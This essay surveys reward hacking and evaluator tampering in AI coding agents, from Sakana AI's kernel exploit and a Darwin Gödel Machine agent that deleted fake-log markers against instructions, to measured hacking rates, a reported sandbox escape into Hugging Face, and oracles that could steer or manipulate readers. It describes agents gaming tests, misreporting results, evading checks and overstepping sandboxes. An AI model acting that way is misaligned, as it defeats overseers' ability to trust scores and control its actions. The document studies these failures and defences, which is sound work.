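On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write kernels and evolutionary search to speed them up. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how several language models propose kernels in batches and an evaluator discards those whose output differs from the PyTorch reference. Later prompts include up to five of the correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. The company reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. It reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks, and speed-ups of 50 times or more on a few operations. It also released a dataset of more than 17,000 kernels, which it described as verified.

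Outsiders failed to confirm the speed-ups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user who inspected some of the kernels. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that by 24 February the company had admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. This was the same exploit as the do-nothing kernel's if the reference had left the right answer in memory, but it was tampering if a program had overwritten the evaluator's memory. In either case, "verified" meant only that a kernel had passed the evaluator that the search was optimizing against, so thousands of passes could all share the same fault.

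The company's next system gives a clearer case of tampering. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves by rewriting its own program. Its language model stays fixed, but it can edit the surrounding code for tools and workflow. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on a benchmark. Over 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. Much of this gain seems genuine, rather than the result of tricks that work only on SWE-bench's tests. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

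In a side experiment, the researchers set the system to eliminate fake logs, in which the underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run the tests and they had all passed, though it had run nothing. The agent's code added markers to the record whenever a real tool ran. The evaluator checked for the same markers in the model's own text, which would mean the model was imitating a tool. One agent legitimately scored 1.67 out of a possible 2. Another reached 2 after only two modifications, but it had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The evaluator therefore had no markers to find and reported no fakes.

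The markers were part of the evaluator's records, so removing them was tampering. But the agent's own code wrote the markers, and its whole task was to edit that code, so the evaluator relied on records kept by the candidate it was judging. The functions that checked for markers were hidden from the agent, and Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when these functions were visible to it. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that the researchers caught the problem because the archive preserves every change.

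### Is the filter or the generator responsible?

A selection rule that keeps high scorers will keep a program that disables the tests, even if the program arose by accident. Alternatively, a generator with information about how tests work may write such a program deliberately, in which case selection contributes little. Sakana AI's systems combined selection with language models that contain a great deal of information about tests, so their results cannot show which of the two happened.

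Older experiments can. In digital evolution, a computer makes random changes to a population of programs, keeps the ones that score best, and repeats this over many generations. The source of variation has no model of the evaluator, or of anything else. Several of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected from researchers in the field concern tests:

- Researchers used GenProg, which repairs software by evolution, on a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, in which nothing is out of order.
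- In another project, a limit on processor time led GenProg to produce programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.
- Elsewhere, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some target files. One program deleted the target files when it ran, after which it and all its peers received perfect scores.
- In a 1997 class at the University of Texas, students' programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by asking for a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

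The empty list and the sleeping programs satisfied weak tests. The other two programs changed something that determined the score, the target files in one case and the opponent's ability to play in the other. Selection alone can therefore find interventions, even when nothing in the system represents the evaluator or intends to deceive it.

Once the files were deleted, the same damaged evaluator scored every program, so the program that had deleted them gained no advantage over the others. Tampering with a shared evaluator can make all its scores worthless without helping the program responsible. An engineer who inspected only the winner might find a broken program that hadn't deleted the files, and no sign of what had gone wrong.

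The anecdotes are limited evidence. The organizers chose the most striking ones from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what blind selection can do but not how often it does it. The searches also ran for many generations, each building on the winners of the last, so they involved more than a single choice from a list.

Current models often cheat without such help. After o3 had planned the kernel that fetched the reference answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On a different task, telling the model to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. METR was neither keeping the best of many attempts nor rewarding the model for its scores, and it takes the behavior as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned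 reward. If that is right, selection during training shaped the model's habits, and the model now produces exploits on its first attempt.

As with sampled answers, the rate among single attempts is therefore the figure to look at. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would include at least one hack about half the time. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, the rate was 30.4%, as Zhong and colleagues cite it. There, ten attempts would include a hack 97% of the time. (The rate varies from task to task, so these are only rough figures.)

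### How often models hack coding tasks

Published rates of reward hacking in code range from under 1% to over 70%, largely because they measure different things. The two METR figures come from the same model. METR suggests they differ because the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to exploit and may also have given the model the idea of exploiting it. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

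*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) made it easy for coding agents to cheat but didn't ask them to. It gave agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with the test script and most of the test cases, all of which the agent could edit. It held back up to ten test cases per problem, watched for edits to the test files, and had language models and then humans review suspicious solutions. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5) hard-coded answers to test cases 0.7% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Code (with Sonnet 4) did so 2.1% of the time. Google's Gemini CLI (with Gemini 2.5 Pro) never did, but it modified a test file on one problem.

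The remaining nine problems had faulty tests. One problem allowed any positive integer as part of the answer, but its test accepted only 20250126. On these nine, the three agents hard-coded answers to four, three and two problems respectively, and honestly solved two, one and two. But when a test accepts only one arbitrary answer, an honest solution has little chance of passing, so selection favors hard-coded answers. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the contrast is large.

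Zhong and colleagues instead measured how many evaluators have a weakness that a model can find when it looks for one. They took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents and told three leading models to pass the tests without solving the tasks. The models could not see the tests' source code. At least one model succeeded on 323 of the tasks (16%). A language model judged which passes were hacks, and a manual check of the first 49 affected tasks found no false alarms. The study did not measure how often models would look for such weaknesses without being told to.

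Comparing public scores with hidden ones gives still higher figures. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, studied agents that repeatedly revise a program after seeing its score. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimizations raised the visible score without any gain on hidden tasks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contest problems, the share was 46.8%. It also grew with the length of the search, from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after a hundred. The paper classes all of these cases as reward hacking, but its definition also covers programs that fit the visible tests by luck.

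Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) call the same pattern overfitting in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They collected 121 runs of evolutionary search into a dataset, EvoTrace, and re-scored 30 combinations of system and contest problem on the contests' private tests. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. Neither study counts tampering separately, so neither shows how much of the gap involved an intervention.

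### Does it increase with capability?

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison of model generations. It covers 3,810 passing attempts from five benchmarks. AI judges recorded a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly bypassed the task and had affected, or meant to affect, its grade by doing so. The table gives the percentage of passed tasks with a violation on SWEBench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs.

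| Developer | Older model | Later model | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

These figures trended upward until mid-2026, then fell with the newest models. A small part of the fall is an artifact, because a model that stops cheating on a task may then fail it, and failed tasks are not counted. Even on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4. Luo and colleagues did not equalize the models' settings, such as network access, and warn against treating the rates as fixed properties of the models. On Terminal-Bench, another of the five benchmarks, the rates are much lower, and the rate for Anthropic's models rose from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1.

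The violations were concentrated in a few recurring weaknesses, mainly access to a project's version history, where agents could find the reference solution. This counts as reading the evaluator's data under the classification above, so the 73% rate does not mean that agents altered the evaluator on 73% of tasks.

*EVILGENIE* reports broadly similar results for earlier models. Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend in hacking over time and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, though they note that hacking may have moved to harder tasks than the ones they tested.

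These results are evidence against the claim that more capable generators inevitably produce more exploits, since the rate can fall from one generation to the next. They do not show that the problem is solved. Finding no violations on 96 tasks is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, and at that rate repeated sampling would quickly produce violations. METR also warns that penalizing detected hacks may teach models to hack in ways the detector misses. It suggests using a detector to find flaws in the scoring code and then fixing the code, which does not teach the model to hide its hacks.

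### Protecting the evaluator

Held-out tests are the standard remedy for a program that fits only the visible tests. They work against hard-coded answers, but Gabor and colleagues found that they can miss other hacks. In three cases, Claude Code used a shortcut that didn't solve the general problem but passed every test, because the held-out cases were as unrepresentative as the visible ones. Gemini edited a test file, but its solution passed the held-out tests, so they didn't reveal the edit. Some honest solutions failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an unusual case. Language models that read the code were much better at detecting hacks when the problem was clear, and the held-out tests added little.

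Even blind evolution can produce programs that evade a separate test. Lehman and colleagues describe how the biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction still sped up, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, so some of them still passed. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the normal environment and removing any lineage that sped up. Isolating and protecting the test would not have helped, because the organisms only behaved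 differently during it and never changed it.

A kernel's reported time can be checked against the hardware's physical limits. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the relevant number format, so the multiplication takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data to and from memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the arithmetic. If a kernel reports a time shorter than 0.14 milliseconds, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab concludes that something is wrong. This check catches the infinite speed-up and most do-nothing kernels. It cannot catch a program that tampers with the clock to report 0.2 milliseconds, and it does not test whether the output is correct.

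Asking a model to criticize its own work takes fewer resources but is less reliable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism reduced hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, did not consistently reduce it on ALE-Bench, and made it more frequent in some settings.

Zhong and colleagues automate the search for weaknesses with what they call a hacker–fixer loop. One model, the hacker, tries to pass a task's tests without doing the task. When it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, changes the tests to block the exploit. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stands only if the solver still passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. The hacker may be weaker than the models that later attack the evaluator, but it can read the tests' source code, which partly makes up for this.

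The repairs worked very well on KernelBench. A stronger model that had descriptions of publicly known exploits succeeded in 62% of its attacks before the repairs and in none afterwards. For two stronger models without these hints, success rates fell from 76% and 61% to zero. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the success rate fell only from 50% to 39% for known exploits, and from 39% to 17% for attacks without hints. A likely reason is that the KernelBench tasks in the experiment all use the same evaluator, so a repair made for one protects the rest, whereas much of the testing in Terminal-Bench is specific to each task.

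The loop includes a solver because a fixer can make tests so strict that legitimate programs fail. To save effort on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with the reference solution. The fixer then blocked a standard way of loading custom kernels along with the exploits, and the loop did not detect this because the reference solution never loaded kernels that way.

One task from their audit shows why a single repair is seldom enough. The agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the tests used a system tool to list them. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, others started a dummy process that looked like the display software, and others replaced the tool itself with a script that printed the three resolutions. In the last case, the tests ran as designed but got a false reading. Checking that the tool is genuine would leave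 the other two exploits open. Luo and colleagues met the same difficulty when they repaired benchmarks, because blocking the path one agent had taken to the answers could leave another path open. They therefore repeat the old exploit against each repair and also run new attempts. No attempt they evaluated against their final repairs reached the answers, although they tested this in only three case studies.

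An engineer can isolate candidates from each other by starting each one in a fresh copy of the environment. When a program deleted the target files, this would have kept the other programs' scores correct, but the program that deleted them would still have got a perfect score. To prevent that too, the engineer has to put the evaluator where the program cannot reach it, for example by running the timing and the comparison in a separate process. Neither kind of isolation improves weak tests or stops an agent from reading answers that are inside its environment, as they were in the version histories.

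Isolation also has to hold against programs written by increasingly skilled programmers. In an early version of the *Incident-Arena* (2026) tasks, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run code on the grader's own machine. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, models it was evaluating escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation.

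## Predictions that are read before they come true

People must read a forecast to use it, so engineers can't isolate it from its readers as they can isolate a program from its evaluator. An oracle, an AI system restricted to answering questions, can affect the world through what people do with its answers, even if it has no access to files or clocks. If it forecasts a share price, its readers trade on the forecast and move the price.

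*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the example of a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. Such a prediction is self-confirming, because its publication makes it true. Other predictions defeat themselves, as when drivers avoid a road because a traffic jam is forecast. Researchers call both kinds performative prediction, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data that the predictive model causes.

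People do adapt to forecasts in this way. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants faced the same choice in five consecutive rounds. After each round they learned the AI's prediction, their own choice and its outcome. The AI never updated its predictions, but participants adjusted their behavior to them, which made the predictions more accurate. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the AI was improving.

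### How accuracy can reward influence

A scoring rule S(F, o) gives a score to the answer o once the true value F is known. The rule is proper if the expected score is highest when o equals E(F), the expected value of F. Squared error with a minus sign is proper, because its expectation splits into two parts:

E[−(F − o)²] = −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)²

The variance, Var(F), measures how widely F spreads around its average. If the answer has no effect on F, the oracle cannot change the variance, so it gets the highest expected score by honestly answering E(F).

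Once people read the answer, both E(F) and Var(F) can depend on o. An answer can then score well by making the outcome easier to predict. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), proper scoring rules reward honesty when predictions don't affect outcomes, but when they do, the rules create an incentive to push outcomes towards extremes.

Suppose an oracle forecasts whether a struggling theatre will still be open next year, and donors read the forecast. If the oracle announces a probability o, the theatre survives with probability 0.3 + 0.5o. The only self-confirming answer is 60%, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. If the oracle announces 100%, the theatre survives with probability 80%, and the expected squared error is 0.20. Announcing 100% overstates the theatre's chance by 20 percentage points but scores better because of its effect on the donors. If the theatre had an 80% chance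 whatever the oracle announced, the best answer would be 80%.

Sometimes more than one answer would prove correct if announced. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider an event that has an 80% chance of happening if the oracle announces 80% and a 30% chance if it announces 30%. Either answer would be correct, but the expected squared error is 0.16 for the first and 0.21 for the second. An oracle that maximizes its expected score therefore announces 80%, and in doing so chooses which future occurs. They worry that a very capable oracle could bring about a world without living or free human beings, because such worlds may be the most predictable.

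It is less clear that a real system would choose answers this way, because developers need not train it on the effects of its predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* argues that it could if it searches among possible predictions and compares their expected scores, either by design or because it learned to. An oracle that exploits its influence and one that ignores it would fit historical data equally well, because the data contain no cases in which the oracle's own answer changed the outcome. Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect the second, honest kind. Both kinds of oracle have to estimate probabilities, but the exploiting kind also has to work out which announcement would score best, and training may favor the simpler procedure.

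### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to reward accuracy without rewarding influence. They deliberately assume a pessimistic case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it, after which it would collect the maximum reward. An oracle that maximizes reward would choose such an answer. Shutting it down before anyone reads the answer would remove this incentive, but without a reward for accuracy, it would also have no incentive to answer well.

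Their counterfactual oracle depends on a random event E, called an erasure, which happens with some small probability each time someone asks a question.

- If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read its answer.
- If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and pays the score S(F, o).

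The reward is therefore I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is

P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]

The probability of an erasure, P(E), is the same for every answer, so it does not affect which answer is best. The other factor is the expected score when nobody reads the answer. In that case F cannot depend on o, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E), and the oracle cannot change the variance of F either. Since S is proper, the best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F in a world where nobody saw the prediction.

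*Understanding Agent Incentives* reaches the same result with causal diagrams. When people read the oracle's answer, the answer can affect the world, but the world cannot affect the reward. The reward depends on the world only when nobody reads the answer, so the oracle never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world at the same time.

Many scoring rules would work, because S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o) is proper for any smooth, strictly convex function g (a curve that always bends upwards). Its expected value is the height at E(F) of the tangent to the curve at o. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the expected score is highest when o = E(F). With g(o) = o², the rule becomes F² − (F − o)², which is the squared-error rule plus F². The extra term makes no difference in an erased episode. But if people read the answers, it would reward the oracle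 for making F large, so an oracle that forecasts profits could score higher by raising profits.

The automatic system also has to be able to find out the true value. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is only useful if somebody actually tests the treatment after an erasure. (Their paper's other design, which restricts the oracle to a short list of answers, belongs to a later section.)

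### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company i earns 26 − i, so profits range from 25 to 0. If investors and customers do read it, the company earns 0.7 times that base value plus 0.6 times the prediction. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input identified the company, and it learned only from erased episodes.

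For a company with a base profit of 6, the counterfactual answer is 6. When people read it, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-confirming answer x must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so x = 10.5.

| Answer | Error if nobody reads it | Error if people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (counterfactual) | 0 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 (self-confirming) | 4.5 | 0 |

Rewarding erased episodes favors the first answer, and rewarding read ones would favor the second. During training, the error in erased episodes fell to zero, but the error in read episodes did not. More training would not have helped, because the network never learned from outcomes its readers had influenced. Even a perfect counterfactual oracle's read answers would be too low by 0.3 times the base profit. If people asked about all 26 companies equally often, the mean squared error on those answers would be about 19.

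The experiment illustrates the arithmetic but does not test the safety claim. The network only had to learn 26 numbers and had no model of its readers, so it could not have searched for a manipulative answer.

The design does not need a reward function. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version that predicts the next observation in a sequence. A marker in its input indicates an erasure, and the oracle always predicts as if the marker were present. Comparing its predictions with and without the marker estimates how far an answer could move the outcome. For the company above, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5.

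A counterfactual oracle can be seen as a case of online supervised learning, in which a system continues to learn from new examples while in use. Unusually, nobody may see an answer until the episode that the system learns from is over. Paul Christiano's "counterfactual oversight" applies a similar idea to systems that people supervise. After the system has made its decisions, people draw a random subset, label it, and use it as training data. The system cannot behave well only on the training examples, because any decision might become one. Training once on old data gives no such guarantee, since the data become outdated and may contain accidental patterns.

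This guarantee covers an oracle's answers but not their accuracy. The oracle answers 6 in both kinds of episode, but the company earns 6 only in the erased ones.

### The checker and the learner

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic system that scores it. Critics object that the design only shifts the risk of manipulation from people to the scoring system. A very capable oracle's highest-scoring output might alter the price-tracking software so that the recorded price always matches the answer. This would be evaluator tampering, like the sorting function that replaced the code for comparing outputs. It would also be harder to catch, because the design forbids people to look at the output.

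One reply is to make the checker too simple to attack. If the answer is a number, the checker only has to subtract it from a recorded price and square the result. Unlike a test suite, it never runs the answer. This works well for numbers, but a forecast written as an essay needs a judge that can read, and AI judges can be manipulated by what they read. The design also assumes that the oracle has no other way to affect the world, but a capable system might find one, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped their test environment in July 2026.

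The oracle learns only from erasures, which have to be rare if people are to get answers. If one question in a hundred leads to an erasure, the oracle needs about 50,000 questions to learn from 500 of them. The zero rewards in the other episodes shrink the expected reward of every answer by the same factor, so in theory they do no harm, but they can mislead a learner with limited data, which would see mostly zeros whatever it answered. Under the squared-error rule, a perfect answer also scores zero, so a naive learner could treat every answer that people read as perfect.

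The obvious remedy is to skip the learning step whenever people read the answer, as the company experiment did. Developers can also train the oracle on historical data first and then use erasures to keep it up to date. An oracle that is still exploring might produce a dangerous message by accident, and people would probably read it. But the reward doesn't favor such messages, so they should stay about as likely as they would be in a random draw.

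### Repeated questions, rivals and copies

An operator who needs an answer may want to ask again if it is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, and their company model shows why. Suppose that after each erasure the operator asks a second counterfactual oracle the same question. If the second answer is also erased, nobody reads a prediction, so the second oracle learns to answer 6. But when the first oracle's answer is erased, people nearly always read the second oracle's 6, and the company earns 7.8. The first oracle therefore learns to answer about 7.8. With a third oracle, the first would answer about 8.9, and with a long enough chain it would approach the self-confirming 10.5.

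Rubi and Johannes expect this in practice, because operators will want all their questions answered and may ask the same thing in different words. A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, suggested an oracle that assumes all its future answers will be erased as well. Armstrong replied that if one erasure has probability ε, n in a row have probability εⁿ, and that the oracle would be predicting how a very frustrated operator behaves. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid repeated questions.

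The design can also fail when nobody repeats a question, if there are two oracles. Suppose two firms each ask a counterfactual oracle about the company, and either answer is enough to influence investors. When one oracle's answer is erased, people usually still read the other's. Each oracle therefore learns to answer 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's answer. The only stable result is for both to answer 10.5, or slightly less if erasures are not extremely rare. Rubi and Johannes make this argument using the example of OpenAI and DeepMind asking their oracles about semiconductor prices. They conclude that the oracle would have to predict a world in which oracles cannot exist, but nobody knows how to train for this, since no real episode takes place in such a world. Such a prediction would also be a poor guide to questions about AI policy. They suggest predicting instead what would happen if a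 simpler system with fixed answers replaced the oracle.

Even oracles that never see each other's answers might be a problem. A commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an answer that would lead people to release all future oracles. An oracle considering this answer might reason that earlier oracles in the same position probably chose it too. Choosing it would not change what they did, but it would be evidence that one of them had already succeeded and that the oracle's own release was near.

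In reply to a related objection, Armstrong said that the operators can define the reward to cover a single episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer. If training produces a system that optimizes only for the current episode, this solves the problem of an oracle that plans ahead, but not of one that reasons about its copies. Rubi and Johannes note that an oracle that considers only what its answer causes would give the same answers in training as one that also treats its answer as evidence about other oracles, so training may not reveal which kind it has produced.

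They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world it predicts. In their view, predicting a counterfactual world is safer only to the extent that it makes an oracle consequence-blind. A person who is asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman knows that the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer to impress friends. An oracle could likewise describe a world where nobody reads its answer, but slant the description to influence the real world, for example to get easier questions later. Scoring answers that are erased unread discourages slanting that makes them less accurate, but doesn't discourage the oracle from picking the more influential of two answers that would score equally well.

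### Messages from the unread world

An accurate forecast can be dangerous if it reproduces something dangerous. Suppose the operators plan for a team of experts to spend a year on a problem after an erasure and then write a report, and they ask the oracle to predict the text. The oracle gets the highest reward by predicting exactly what the report would say. If a hostile AI would take control during that year and write the report, an accurate oracle would reproduce the AI's message, and the operators would read it. The hostile AI, not the oracle, would have chosen the message for its effect on the operators.

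One suggested precaution is to have the oracle produce many sample reports and publish only a statistic about them, with random noise added. Differential privacy, a method for protecting individual records in a database, limits how much any single record can change the probability of a published result. If the limit is 1% per report and a hostile AI wrote ten of a hundred reports, the ten together could change the probability of any result by only about 10%. But the same limit applies to the honest reports, so the statistic would convey almost none of their content either.

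### Answers that stay true once read

A forecast that assumes nobody will read it suits some purposes. A town that asks how many houses a flood will damage may want to know what will happen if nobody acts on the warning, but an investor who asks about next year's profit usually wants to know what the profit will be. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle, which makes this kind of forecast, describes the wrong world because its assumption "I never learn this answer" is false as soon as the person who asked reads the answer.

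The oracle can instead look for an answer that remains true after publication. Economists proved in the 1950s that such an answer exists if the outcome responds continuously to the announcement. For a probability, the graph of the outcome against the announcement is then an unbroken curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. It may meet the diagonal more than once, and then the oracle has a choice. In Heitzig's example, investors read a forecast of a startup's chance of success. If the oracle announced 10%, 80% or 90%, the announced figure would come true, and the question gives no reason to prefer one of the three.

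Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a range. The oracle starts with the outcome expected if it says nothing, works out what would happen if it announced that figure, then what would happen if it announced the new figure, and repeats this until the figures settle. The range runs from the first figure to the last. Heitzig proves that the range will be correct however people read it, under three mild conditions: a higher announcement never lowers the outcome, the response has no jumps, and announcing a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the single figures in it would. If the startup has a 40% chance when the oracle is silent, the range is 10% to 40%. For the company with a base profit of 6, the sequence is 6, 7.8, 8.9 and so on, and the range is 6 to 10.5.

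The oracle has nothing left to choose, but the designer still chooses which version of the rule it follows. Another version includes every self-confirming answer and gives the startup a range of 10% to 90%, which is fairer to the optimistic outcomes but much less informative. Both versions also require the oracle to estimate how people would react to announcements it never makes, and no observed outcome can confirm those estimates.

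*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a different remedy, zero-sum competition between predictors. The squared-error formula suggests why this might help. If two predictors forecast the same outcome and each receives its own score minus its rival's, the variance in both scores cancels, so neither gains by making the world more predictable. But subtracting the scores is not a complete solution, because each predictor could still gain by moving the outcome closer to its own forecast than to its rival's.

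### Scientist AI

LawZero, where the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio works, is trying to build a powerful predictor without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presented the plan, called Scientist AI, which separates a model of how the world works from the system that answers questions about it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge the problem of performative prediction. A predictor that ignores its own influence makes systematic errors, while one that allows for it may have an incentive to make its predictions come true. Drawing on Armstrong and O'Rourke, they would train the system only on questions about what would happen if it gave a particular answer q, for many values of q. For the company with a base profit of 6, it should reply that announcing 6 leads to 7.8 and announcing 10.5 leads to 10.5. The system would thus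 forecast the effects of each answer without choosing one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate replies to such questions is still an open problem.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea formally for a predictor that learns from a fixed set of records and is meant to give the probabilities that Bayesian reasoning would assign given those records. Its training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it must not reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions by checking which was more accurate in use. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game.

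A counterfactual oracle learns from new outcomes, but only when its answers were hidden. Bengio and colleagues keep any outcome that follows the predictor's answers out of the current training run, so they don't need to hide answers or wait to check them against what happens. But the predictor then learns nothing new until the next run, and the records for that run may include events that its earlier predictions influenced.

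The paper illustrates consequence-invariance with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If a predictor announces that the probability of a rise is anything from 25% to 75%, that becomes the true probability, so the predictor could steer the number. To bring it to 5, the predictor could announce that a rise is likely whenever the number is below 5 and that a fall is likely whenever it is above. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this. The process works the same way when positive and negative are swapped, so any pull towards 5 on the positive side requires an equal pull towards −5 on the negative side. The predictor could still steer towards zero, which the swap leaves unchanged. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and the paper does not analyze this.

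The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of a specified harm too far despite a safety filter. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards them. They measure neither, and their method for preparing the data is so far only a list of requirements. According to *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, the method is unlikely to work, and the system, if it succeeded, would probably run into the same alignment failures as AI agents.

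A separate program, the scaffold, decides which of the predictor's answers to publish. It looks for an answer that the predictor would still give after taking the answer's publication into account. If there are several, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. It publishes nothing if the answer would make harm too much more likely than silence would. The scaffold therefore chooses between futures. Rubi and Johannes warn that choosing the self-confirming answer that is best for humanity brings back the problem of aligning an agent, which oracles were supposed to avoid. Bengio and colleagues accept the need for a choice and want it made in code that people can inspect. Heitzig suggests replacing the choice with the fixed rule for ranges.

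The predictor can also supervise an AI agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor forecasts its consequences, and another part of the system permits the patch only if the forecasts stay within set limits. The predictor gains nothing by causing these consequences, but the agent may have chosen the patch because of them.

### What the reader is protected from

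Publishing a counterfactual oracle's answer still changes the outcome. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, the company with a base profit of 6 earns 1.8 more because people read the prediction. But the oracle would still answer 6 if readers ignored the prediction, or if they panicked and ruined the company. The effect on readers does not influence which answer is selected, provided the checker is sound and no other oracle's answer replaces the erased one.

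A forecast can still cause harm as a side effect. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast. The oracle truthfully answers 5%, the depositors panic and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Erasure removes the reward for searching through all possible answers to find one that would make the bank fail, but it doesn't prevent a truthful answer from having that effect.

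## Choosing among all possible plans

Unlike a forecast, which may change its subject by accident, a plan is meant to change something. Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system for the plan that would most reduce recorded deaths from cancer. The system predicts the results of each plan, prints the best one and stops. One plan buys scanners and lowers recorded deaths by 20%. Another changes how doctors fill in death certificates. Just as many patients die under this plan, but it lowers recorded deaths by 60%, so the system prints it.

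A program can change w, the state of the evaluator and the world, while a test suite is scoring it. A planner only predicts the state w(x) that each plan x would bring about and ranks the plans by S(x, w(x)), without changing w. But every plan except doing nothing is a proposed intervention, and the planner chooses one for its predicted effects. Choosing the plan differs from intervening only because somebody still has to carry it out.

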